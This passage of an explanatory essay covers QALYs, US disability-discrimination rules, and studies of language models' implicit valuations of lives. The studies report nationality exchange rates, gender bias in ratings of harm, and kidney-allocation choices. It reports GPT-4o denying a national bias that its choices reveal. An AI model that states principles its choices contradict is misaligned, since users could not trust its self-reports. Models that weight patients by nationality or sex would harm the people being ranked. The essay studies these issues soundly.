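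Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed the arguments in 82 papers about whose scores to use. Supporters of patients' scores think that patients know what a condition is like, while outsiders concentrate on what someone has lost and forget that people adapt. One paper gives the example of a cyclist who becomes paraplegic and takes up wheelchair sport. Supporters of the public's scores argue that taxpayers should decide how to spend their money and that patients have an interest in the result. Adaptation can also make patients' scores misleading, because people who have given up hope of doing certain things may rate their lives highly. A health service that relied on those scores would see little reason to treat them. NICE uses the public's scores, while Sweden's pricing agency prefers scores from people who have the condition.

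Using patients' own scores would not settle the objection to QALYs. For the people with back pain, it would raise the value assigned to an extra year of life from 0.632 to 0.731, which is still less than a healthy person's year. Researchers can test whether the public misjudges disability, but whether a year with a disability should count for less when a life is at stake is a moral question.

### Limits on QALYs since 2010

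Congress addressed the moral question directly in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The relevant section, quoted in a letter to HHS from the asthma and allergy charity AAFA (2023), bars a research institute created by the act from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to recommend care. It also bars the health secretary from using such a threshold to decide what Medicare covers or pays for. Under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, officials negotiating Medicare drug prices may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024, *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*).

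A 2024 regulation applies more widely, because it binds hospitals, state Medicaid programmes and other bodies that receive HHS funding. It implements Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bans disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Value assessment methods* (2024) bars these bodies from denying people care, or giving them an unequal opportunity to receive it, by using a tool that values extending a life less because of disability. For example, according to HHS's fact sheet, a funded body deciding which drugs to cover may not count extra years with cystic fibrosis as worth less.

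Another part of the regulation governs medical treatment, including transplants and emergency triage. Doctors may refuse a treatment that would not work, but they may not refuse one because they think a disabled person's life has less value. HHS (2024) notes that refusing to treat a patient's heart condition because the patient has Down syndrome would probably be unlawful if a similar patient without Down syndrome would be treated. This would give children with Down syndrome some of the protection required under Harris's principle.

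The regulation does not ban QALYs outright. Academic researchers may still use them. Health bodies may still credit a treatment for improving a disabled person's quality of life, which avoids the problem with HHS's 1992 analysis. If a study prices a drug by several methods, a Medicaid agency may use the prices from the methods that do not discount extra years of life. HHS also declined to require that scores come from patients, though it warned that the way researchers produce scores is subject to the law if someone uses those scores to discriminate.

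When HHS consulted on the regulation, some people argued that QALYs cannot be discriminatory because they value improvements in quality of life, which other measures may ignore. Ma, Neumann and colleagues, in *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, offer some support for this. In 9 of the 11 published analyses they examined, the disabled group gained more QALYs or had more favourable cost-effectiveness results. This is no legal defence, however, because HHS's position is that favouring disabled people in one part of a formula does not excuse discounting their extra years in another. The discounting is also not excused if officials consider other factors before they decide.

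### Lawsuits and bills up to late 2026

The ban on discounting extra life was still in force in late 2026, although several states had challenged the regulation that contains it in *Texas v. Kennedy*. According to a timeline by the disability rights organisation DREDF (2026), seventeen states sued in September 2024, and nine of them filed a new complaint in January 2026. In May, the states asked the court to strike down the entire rule (*Corrected Joint Motion for Entry of Final Judgment*, 2026).

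In June the Justice Department concluded that federal law does not require states to serve disabled people in the community instead of in institutions. HHS, which had been defending the regulation, then settled with the remaining states. On 23 September the court struck down only the provisions on community living. It dismissed the states' other claims but left them free to sue again, so the rest of the regulation survives, though no court has ruled that it is valid.

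HHS has proposed a narrower definition of disability that excludes some cases of gender dysphoria, and it has postponed deadlines for making websites accessible. Neither change affects the rules on medical treatment or on valuing life extension.

Some members of Congress want a broader ban. Washington Examiner's *House votes to ban use of ‘quality-adjusted life years’* reports that the House voted 211 to 208 for a bill to stop all federally funded health programmes from using QALYs to determine coverage. That bill did not become law. The U.S. Congress' *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) is a new version, but Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) records no action since it went to two committees on the day it was introduced. The new bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

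### Counting every added year as one

The best-known alternative to the QALY is the equal-value life year. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a private American organisation that assesses drug prices, uses it in its evaluations. Each year that a treatment adds to someone's life counts as one, whatever the person's health. An improvement in quality counts only during the years the patient would have lived anyway. With one existing treatment as the comparison,

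equal-value life years = added years + (years the patient would have lived anyway × improvement in quality)

Economists have also proposed a measure called health years in total, which counts improvements in quality of life during the added years too. Suppose a disabled patient has two years left at a quality of 0.7. Three drugs would score as follows.

| Drug and its effect | QALYs | Equal-value life years | Health years in total |
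|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten more years, quality stays at 0.7 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| B: ten more years, quality rises to 1 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| C: no more years, quality rises to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A healthy person who gained ten years would score 10 on every measure. Equal-value life years therefore remove the disabled patient's disadvantage with drug A. But drug B scores only 0.6 more than drug A on this measure, although it also frees the patient from the disability during the ten added years. Health years in total count that improvement fully, but they assign 13.6 years of benefit to someone who will live for 12.

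Lakdawalla and Doctor show that both alternatives can be inconsistent over time. Suppose drug A becomes the standard treatment and drug B then replaces it. Drug B adds no years beyond drug A, so the equal-value measure uses QALYs instead and gives it 3.6 (12 years × 0.3). The two steps together score 13.6, but moving directly to drug B scores 10.6. The patient ends up with the same life either way, yet the total benefit depends on the order in which companies invented the drugs.

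They also cite a proof by Hasman and Østerdal that any ranking based on equal-value life years can place a policy above one that everyone prefers. Suppose every patient facing immediate death would prefer nine more years in full health to ten years at a quality weight of 0.7. The equal-value measure would still rank the ten years higher. This is a serious objection if the aim is to give patients what they want. It matters less if the aim is to stop officials from ranking people by disability, but the measure also affects choices between treatments for the same person.

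Lakdawalla and Doctor favour a method called GRACE, which Lakdawalla helped to develop. It accounts for people's attitudes to health risks and for any disability they had before they became ill. Under certain assumptions about those attitudes, a permanent disability does not reduce the value GRACE assigns to a longer life. Lakdawalla and Doctor acknowledge, however, that it does not avoid discrimination in every case.

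Families USA's *QALY Comment* (2024) asked HHS to state that equal-value life years were acceptable. HHS refused to approve or ban any method by name, but said a measure that does not discount extra life probably complies with that part of the regulation. The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, describes equal-value life years as one of several alternatives to the QALY. In reply to an earlier council report, ICER argued that rejecting cost-effectiveness analysis would also hurt disabled patients, because high drug prices unrelated to how well the drugs work make care harder to afford.

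### An algorithm trained on public preferences

No court appears to have applied these rules to an algorithm trained on the public's moral judgments. But HHS made clear in 2024 that Section 504 covers discrimination through algorithms and artificial intelligence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department found that many states and hospitals had rationed intensive care using formulas that discriminated against disabled and older people, and it worked with several states to change them.

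Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also prohibits discrimination by race, sex and age, among other things. HHS's rule under that section applies to tools that support decisions about patient care, including artificial intelligence. A court struck down parts of the rule on gender identity in October 2025, but its other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026).

| What the algorithm does | Position in late 2026 | Basis |
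|---|---|---|
| Counts a disabled patient's extra years for less | Unlawful if a body with HHS funding uses it to limit care | Text of the regulation |
| Credits improvements in a disabled patient's quality of life | Allowed in valuing treatments | HHS's explanation |
| Prefers female patients because the public does | Almost certainly unlawful | Inference from the ban on sex discrimination |
| Prefers younger patients because the public does | Probably unlawful unless an exception applies | Inference |
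| Prefers patients without an unrelated health problem | Probably unlawful without medical evidence | Inference |

Freedman and colleagues' experimental tie-break for kidney exchange gave lower scores to patients who were older, had drunk heavily or had skin cancer in remission. American law can treat an illness in remission as a disability if it would seriously limit the person when active. A hospital could defend the lower score if it had evidence that the transplant would be less likely to succeed. But the scores came from people's choices between brief descriptions of patients, not from evidence about survival.

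The hospital might reply that the tie-break never reduces the number of transplants and that someone has to lose a tie. This argument is better than most because it doesn't treat one life as worth less than another when the numbers differ. Even so, the tie-break strongly affected who found a match in the simulations, which looks like unequal opportunity. The legal case against the penalty for drinking is less certain, because HHS treated alcoholism as a disability in 1992, but not everyone who has five drinks a day is an alcoholic.

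Age is harder to judge because the federal law on age discrimination has exceptions, including for programmes that need to consider age to operate normally or meet a statutory aim. The lung allocation score gives points to patients under 18, so American policy allows some use of age. A hospital that preferred a 30-year-old to a 70-year-old only because survey respondents did would have a weaker case than one that relied on a medical reason or a statute.

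Deleting disability from the list of features might not be enough. Boerstler and colleagues' kidney survey told participants how many hours each patient could work after a transplant. A model trained on such answers could rank many disabled patients lower even if disability was not one of its features. HHS has warned that expected long-term survival and the amount of care a patient will need can also be discriminatory criteria. A hospital could not avoid responsibility by buying the software from someone else, because the regulation covers contracts and licences.

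Oregon's figures suggest that an auditor could check the effect of the disputed weights by replacing them with a constant, running the algorithm again and counting how many patients change places. In 1992 HHS demanded evidence that unlawful factors had no effect on the list, a standard that few models trained on forced choices would likely meet. An algorithm would be safer if it used the public's answers only to balance neutral considerations, such as waiting time against travel distance, and counted everyone's extra years equally.

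These health rules do not apply to most driverless cars, because they bind only health programmes and bodies that receive HHS money or take part in certain federal schemes. A private carmaker that they do not cover could program its cars to give disabled pedestrians less weight without breaking these rules, though German law forbids it.

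## Language models that absorb judgments about lives without a vote

Federal officials could check how much Oregon's disputed survey scores mattered because the state had written them down. A language model has no list of weights for lives, but when researchers make a model choose between groups of people thousands of times, its answers are consistent enough to estimate weights from. The public did not vote for these weights, and developers do not seem to have chosen them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, note that the weights often reflect preferences the developers did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

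### Where the preferences could come from

A model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out that this text comes from sources with very different values, and that users of the discussion site Reddit, for example, are very different from the wider population. A journalist can cover a flood in one country and ignore one in another without being asked whose life matters more, but a model that learns from a million such articles may reproduce the imbalance.

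Developers then adjust the model's behaviour. In one method, hired annotators compare possible replies, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. An annotator who picks a reply for its helpful tone also rewards whatever attitude to women or foreigners it contains. Another method uses a document the developer has written. In Anthropic's version, described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a second model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle from a "constitution". OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

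Researchers disagree about which of these matters most. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, suspect the original text, because models from different companies have more similar preferences as they get larger, and they probably learned from much of the same material. Trhlik and colleagues also blame the text and argue that later training mostly changes a model's style. But Fulgu and Capraro had earlier found a related bias, that GPT models treated violence against men as more acceptable than violence against women, and they pointed to later training as the source. Outsiders can't settle the question while companies keep their data and methods secret.

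The answer affects who could correct the weights. If they come from annotators, a developer could recruit different ones or ask them different questions, but if they come from the text, the people responsible are millions of writers, most of whom never knew they were contributing. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) distinguishes including people's data in a system from letting them help decide how it behaves. Critics of the voting system for cars could at least identify its questions, its answers and the formula for combining them, and object to each.

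### Distance from the average visitor

For *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models. They ranged from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most configurations answered 10,000 dilemmas, and those that reason at length before answering did 5,000. Takemoto estimated the same nine effects that the original survey had measured in people, then calculated how far each model was from the human results:

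D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m stands for the model's effects and h for the human ones. The distance D shrank roughly in proportion to S^−0.10, where S is the model's size. A model ten times larger was about 21% closer to the human results, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for only half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length were closer to the human answers, particularly among the smaller models.

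Takemoto calls a smaller distance better alignment, though he adds that he means agreement with this set of answers, not with a universal moral standard. These are very different things. The table applies his formula to imaginary models, using the human effects listed in the section on Germany. Each model matches the average visitor except where stated.

| Imaginary model | Distance from the human average |
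|---|---|
| Ignores sex | 0.12 |
| Favours women twice as strongly as visitors did | 0.12 |
| Ignores sex, fitness and social status | 0.40 |
| Ignores sex, fitness, social status and age | 0.63 |
| Chooses at random | 1.07 |

A model that followed the German ban on ranking people would score 0.63, more than halfway to the score for choosing at random. To improve that score, a developer would have to make the model favor executives over homeless people. The measure also gives the same score to a model that ignores a bias and one that doubles it.

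Closeness to the average is therefore a poor target, at least for sex, fitness and status, where most people chose equal treatment once a survey offered it. A model that matched the clicks perfectly would copy choices people made when they couldn't choose equal treatment. Each of the nine effects is still useful on its own. For example, an auditor who decided in advance that sex should make no difference could measure how far its effect is from zero.

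### Ten American lives for one Japanese

The best-known figures on how models value lives come from Mazeika and colleagues. They showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 imagined outcomes and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent. They then estimated a utility for each outcome from these choices, using a statistical model related to the one behind the voting system for cars. The largest models were highly consistent, and their choices among three outcomes formed a cycle like Ana, Ben and Chloe's in fewer than 1% of cases.

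To compare lives in different countries, the researchers varied the number of lives and fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

N is the number of lives and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope a determines how much utility extra lives add, and b is the utility of a single life. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. An exchange rate is how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. If two countries have the same slope, the rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in country 2 per life in country 1.

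By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, weighs one Japanese life about the same as ten American lives. It also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. When asked directly, the model may answer that it favours no country.

A mild preference can produce the ten-to-one figure. Suppose the gap between b₁ and b₂ is 0.5 and the random variation in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1. The model then chooses one Japanese life over one American life 69% of the time. With a slope of 1, the exchange rate is 1.6. With a slope of 0.2, the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices and the exchange rate is 12, yet the model would choose one Japanese life over nine American lives only 52% of the time. These numbers are invented, and GPT-4o's preference may be stronger. A high exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly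 favours a nationality or that it gives little weight to the number of lives, and the second would be alarming for a different reason.

It is also unclear how much these rankings affect what models do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave their own highest-ranked answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. Zhou and Ackerman looked for a more general influence. They measured how seven models ranked lives by nationality and religion, along with animals and policies, then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly pay for an outcome that the model had ranked high or low.

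The prize made no detectable difference. Judges who didn't know which prize was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. So the rankings don't seem to act as goals that models work towards. This is less reassuring when the task is to choose between people. Zhou and Ackerman cite research by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did carry over into their donation advice.

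### The same question inside a different task

People's kidney choices changed from one day to the next, and a model's choices can change with its task. Trhlik and colleagues had five models compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no surrounding task. The outcomes included averting one death in each of seven world regions, gaining or owing money, and stopping someone from shutting down the AI. Each model made 122,500 choices.

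Each model's overall ranking changed little between settings. The average correlation between a model's rankings in two different settings was 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rankings of outcomes about human life changed more. Between the two settings that differed most, the correlation for these outcomes averaged 0.71, and for one Chinese model, Qwen3, it was 0.42.

Ratios between utilities were even less stable. For the median pair across all kinds of outcomes, the largest ratio in the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. For human life compared with money, the ratio changed by a factor of about 1.9. This variation shows that a single number is a poor summary of a model's values, but it doesn't show how far GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate would move, because these are ratios of utility scores, not numbers of lives.

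When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

Asking the question with no surrounding task may not reveal a model's real preferences, since this setting was the second most unusual of the five, after Reddit. Most earlier measurements, including the exchange rates, come from such bare questions, which probably resemble little of what people ask models to do. Trhlik and colleagues did not test medical or legal settings, where a ranking of patients would matter most. They also did not establish whether the task changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user wants to read. The distinction makes no difference to a patient, whose ranking could change either way. A hospital would treat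 it as a fault if a transplant score changed when a nurse copied the same details into another form.

### Harming a woman or a man

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, asked ten models from nine companies whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The victim was a woman in some versions of the question and a man in others. Each model answered each version 50 times on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The victim does not die in these questions, so they measure readiness to harm one person for the sake of many, not the value of a life.

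| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
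| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seven of the ten models rated harm to a man as significantly more acceptable than harm to a woman for at least one kind of violence, and none did the reverse. The gap was usually wider for abuse, perhaps because people associate abuse with violence against women. Some models occasionally refused to answer, but only when the victim was a woman. The other three models treated the sexes identically and would pass a check for sex bias alone, even though DeepSeek's model fully approved of every case and Llama and Copilot approved of none.

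People have a similar bias. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, and the Moral Machine's visitors slightly favoured women. The models may be amplifying a bias they learned from human writing, though Bolzoni and Capraro say their data can't confirm this. If the models are doing this, training has strengthened a preference that nearly all of Bigman and Gray's respondents didn't want self-driving cars to follow when they could choose equal treatment.

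The ratings come from one scenario, in English, so the exact values may not carry over to other questions. The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because every model was given the same wording. Someone who asks two chatbots about the same dilemma may get opposite answers, neither of which either company's customers agreed to.

### Models that rarely hesitate

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, presented in June 2026, comes closer to a real allocation decision. John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini and two colleagues gave nine models cases that people had judged in earlier research, including the studies by Freedman and by Boerstler. In one set of 14 cases, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time.

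This compares many people with one model asked 60 times. A single person asked repeatedly would also mostly give the same answer, as Boerstler's participants did in easy cases, so a model that always does is like one person with firm opinions. But thousands of doctors, patients and relatives could all consult the same model, without encountering the disagreement they would have found among human advisers.

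The models' choices were often unusual. When nothing else differed, models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as people did. But Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependants, whereas most people favoured those with more. When Freedman's eight kinds of patient were ranked, every model's top two and bottom two matched the public's. In the middle of the ranking, many models put light drinking ahead of youth, while the public put youth first. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of other differences.

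In Boerstler's hard cases, most models often chose a different patient than the majority of people did. They tended to give more weight than people did to years of life gained and to how many hours a patient could work after the transplant, and less weight to time spent waiting.

The models seldom chose to flip a coin. When the researchers replaced that option with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", the models still rarely declined to choose.

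Further training on people's answers improved the models' predictions. The researchers trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people, then had the models predict the same people's next ten answers. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77% when it had to choose a patient. It also learned to flip coins, but all the models were poor at predicting when a person would flip one. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice.

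A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, reached 78% on the same task. A hospital that wanted to follow these 132 people's judgments would lose nothing by using the tree, and its staff and patients could read it.

The study recommends judging models by whether they represent the range of reasonable human views and not only the majority's. A developer could take that literally and have a model recommend Patient B to 17% of the doctors who ask, because 17% of people would choose Patient B. This would be random dictatorship again, with the draw hidden from everyone it affected. Telling every doctor how opinion divides and why would be better. Hosseini, who led *Who Gets the Kidney?*, says the team doesn't want to encourage anyone to replace professional judgment with AI.

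### Inviting the public to write the rules

Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about what would make AI safe, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results, which left every decision with the company.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, went further that year and trained a model on what people said. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have read about or discussed generative AI, because the task had confused people in a pilot who had not. This requirement probably excluded a good part of the public, since only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March.

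The researchers started the discussion with 21 statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the original statements and each other's. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or impossible to carry out, which left 275.

To choose among these, the researchers used a measure designed to stop a majority from overruling everyone else. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other:

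score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, its score is 0.81. Suppose instead that the larger group has 80% of the participants, and 98% of them agree, but only 60% of the smaller group does. Overall support is still about 90%, but the score is 0.59, so the statement would miss the cut-off of about 0.72. Either group could block a statement if a little over a quarter of its members declined to support it.

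This protects a minority better than averaging does, but it also removes whatever people disagree about. One proposed statement said the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another said it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Both failed, so the constitution doesn't address the conflict between them. The cut-off had no moral basis. The researchers chose it so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

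The public's constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's document. Anthropic used each constitution to train a small model. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless, but the public's model gave less biased answers on all nine social characteristics in a standard test. The improvement was especially large for disability, perhaps because the public had asked for responses more accessible to disabled people. Survey respondents tend to put disabled people last when choosing whom to save, but people writing general rules for a chatbot asked it to accommodate disabled users.

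Staff of the two organisations, not the public, made the final decisions. They merged similar statements, rewrote them as instructions for training and decided how to train the model. Anthropic published a long list of the judgment calls this involved. It also acknowledged that it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same set of prompts, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. A principle about equality can have little direct effect on choices between patients if no such choice comes up during training.

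OpenAI's 2025 exercise reached more widely but asked less ambitious questions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. The company then recruited about 1,000 participants from 19 countries, a third of whom were in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says they did not read the Model Spec. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts selected by OpenAI, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the rankings.

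A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The model had also learned from earlier human preference data, which may have raised agreement. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. A researcher and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

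OpenAI acknowledges that the process may not be legitimate enough because so much of it is automated. It also notes that people judged each reply in isolation, without considering its effects on society. Still, the company published the data, so outsiders can check its interpretation.

| Exercise | What people judged | What changed | Who made the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, 2023 | Statements about AI safety, some their own | OpenAI promised only a response | OpenAI |
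| Anthropic, 2023 | Proposed rules, mostly their own | A small model trained on the selected rules | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Replies to prompts that OpenAI chose | Some revisions to the Model Spec | OpenAI |

Mazeika and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative. They built profiles of imaginary Americans from census data, collected the preferences of this simulated citizens' assembly and trained a model to match them. The model's political bias fell, even in situations it had not been trained on. The method may be a good way to adjust a model, but a simulated assembly can't give anyone a reason to accept the result, because no citizen took part.

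### Equality in the written rules

None of these exercises asked people whose life should come first, and the resulting rules address the question only in general terms. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) favors the response that best fits "values of universal human equality and treating everyone equally well". Another of its principles calls for acceptance of people of different ages, races, religions and economic backgrounds. The 2023 version of Anthropic's own constitution also required universal equality and opposed discrimination by sex, race and national origin. Participants largely agreed with the fairness section of OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec.

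These principles clearly conflict with valuing one Japanese person's life as much as ten Americans' lives. They give less guidance on which of two patients should receive a single kidney. Treating the patients equally could mean tossing a coin or choosing whoever has waited longer or is more likely to survive. A developer has to pick one of these rules if it wants its model to answer such questions. Otherwise, it could have the model explain the options and decline to rank the patients.

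A written commitment to equality also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. GPT-4o could deny favouring any nationality while making choices that implied it did, so asking a model about its principles is a weak test. A stronger test is to change only the patient's sex or nationality and see whether the recommendation changes. Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest repeating this test for each kind of task the model will perform. Bolzoni and Capraro recommend ongoing audits of models from many companies, because finding no bias in one model is little evidence that another is unbiased.

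## Arguments for and against giving public judgments authority

OpenAI and Anthropic consulted the public about their chatbots but kept the final decision for themselves, as NICE and the American transplant network do. The voting system for driverless cars would have gone further by using the averaged answers to decide who lived. Its defenders can argue that a crowd's errors cancel out, that there is no agreed moral theory to use instead, that people should set the rules they live under, and that the alternative is rule by unelected experts.

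### Do errors cancel out?

In 1785, Condorcet described voting cycles and also proved the best-known result about the wisdom of crowds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the result applies to a majority vote between two options when voters are competent and independent. Voters are competent if each is more likely than not to choose the right option, and independent if one person's error doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

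Applied to a moral survey, the argument has three premises:

1. One of the two outcomes is morally better.
2. Each respondent is more likely than not to recognise it.
3. Respondents make their mistakes independently.

If all three are true, the majority in a large survey is almost certainly right. The table shows how much depends on competence.

| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time (%) | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time (%) |
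|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 |
| 101 | 84 | 16 |
| 1,001 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

If each person is slightly worse than chance at judging a moral question, the majority of a large crowd is almost certainly wrong. Nobody can check whether the public is better or worse than chance on such a question without already knowing the answer, and the past consensus about women and race suggests that it is sometimes worse.

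Independence is also doubtful. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors in a courtroom all see one body of evidence, which can mislead them together. Suppose that 30% of a survey's questions have misleading pictures or wording, and that respondents answer correctly 65% of the time on the good questions and 40% of the time on the misleading ones. They seem competent because they are right 57.5% of the time on average. But the majority of a huge crowd will get almost every good question right and almost every misleading one wrong, so it will be right about 70% of the time, and adding more respondents won't improve that.

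The example also illustrates what *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) calls a fundamental tension between independence and competence. These respondents are competent across all the questions, but they tend to be wrong together on the misleading ones, so their mistakes are not independent. If we consider only the misleading questions, their mistakes may be independent, but the respondents are no longer competent. The Moral Machine introduced a shared influence of this kind by offering no visitor the option of equal treatment.

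A large survey can still remove random slips and show more accurately what people think. It can't show that they are right.

### No agreed theory

The jury theorem assumes that one option really is correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call its main metaphysical assumption in their chapter *Jury Theorems*. Noothigattu and colleagues defended their voting system on nearly the opposite ground, that engineers have no agreed principles to program. Anyone who denies that there are moral truths can't also appeal to the jury theorem. People who think moral truths exist but are disputed can appeal to it, but they still have no way to check whether the voters are competent.

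The argument from disagreement is that since a car has to follow some rule and no moral theory is generally accepted, fairness requires counting everyone's view equally. Moral theories do conflict. Savulescu and colleagues note that several endorse equality but mean different things by it. Utilitarians count everyone's happiness equally, Kantians appeal to a dignity that everyone shares, and strict egalitarians want people to face equal risks.

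The premise about fairness is weaker, since it is itself a moral claim that some people reject. It also leaves open how engineers should combine people's views. Averaging weights, voting on each crash, drawing a voter at random and electing a parliament all treat people equally in some sense, but a minority can do well under one method and lose every dispute under another.

Disagreement among moral theories can't justify following the public on questions where the theories agree. For example, utilitarians, Kantians and contractualists (who ask which rules people would choose without knowing their own position) all reject saving women before men. Disagreement is a stronger reason to follow the public where the theories divide, as they do over whether to save a child before a pensioner.

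### The people who live with the rule

People should have a say in the rules they live under, and everyone who uses a road will live with the rules for driverless cars. That is a reason to give the public's answers some weight, but not necessarily to let them decide the rules. The people answering a survey also may not be the people subject to the rule. A visitor to the Moral Machine could weigh the life of a homeless pedestrian on another continent, who probably never saw the website.

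The argument could also justify letting every owner program their own car, since owners also have to live with the result. Savulescu and colleagues reject this because owners would program their cars to save people like themselves or, more likely, their own families, and everyone would end up worse off. They think governments have to set a common rule. On their view, agreement with public preferences counts in a policy's favour, but other considerations can outweigh it.

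Relying on unelected experts is easy to criticize. Savulescu and colleagues warn against replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few", and note that officials can pick whichever ethicist shares their prejudices. Evidence also suggests that the wording of a case affects philosophers' intuitions as well as other people's. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) discuss a program trained on professional ethicists' intuitions and object that nobody can show those intuitions to be reliable without an independent way of identifying the right answers. The jury argument for public judgments faces the same objection, so it gives no reason to prefer them to the experts'.

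Neither the survey's respondents nor the members of Germany's ethics commission were elected. But the commission had to sign its report and give reasons, and parliament could ignore the report. The survey's million respondents were anonymous, so nobody can ask them to explain their answers, and they hold no office from which they could be removed.

### The Moral Machine team's modest claim

The researchers who ran the Moral Machine want its results to inform policymakers, alongside older methods, without binding them. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they write that nobody should turn the results directly into policy or hand them to engineers to code. The older methods also have problems. Telephone polls reach only people who answer the phone, and official consultations attract mainly people who already know about them and can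 follow the technical language.

The team suggests that officials could use a survey to prepare for the public's reaction or to break a tie when experts can't agree. It cites the German commission's conflicting guidance on reducing injuries and offsetting victims as an example.

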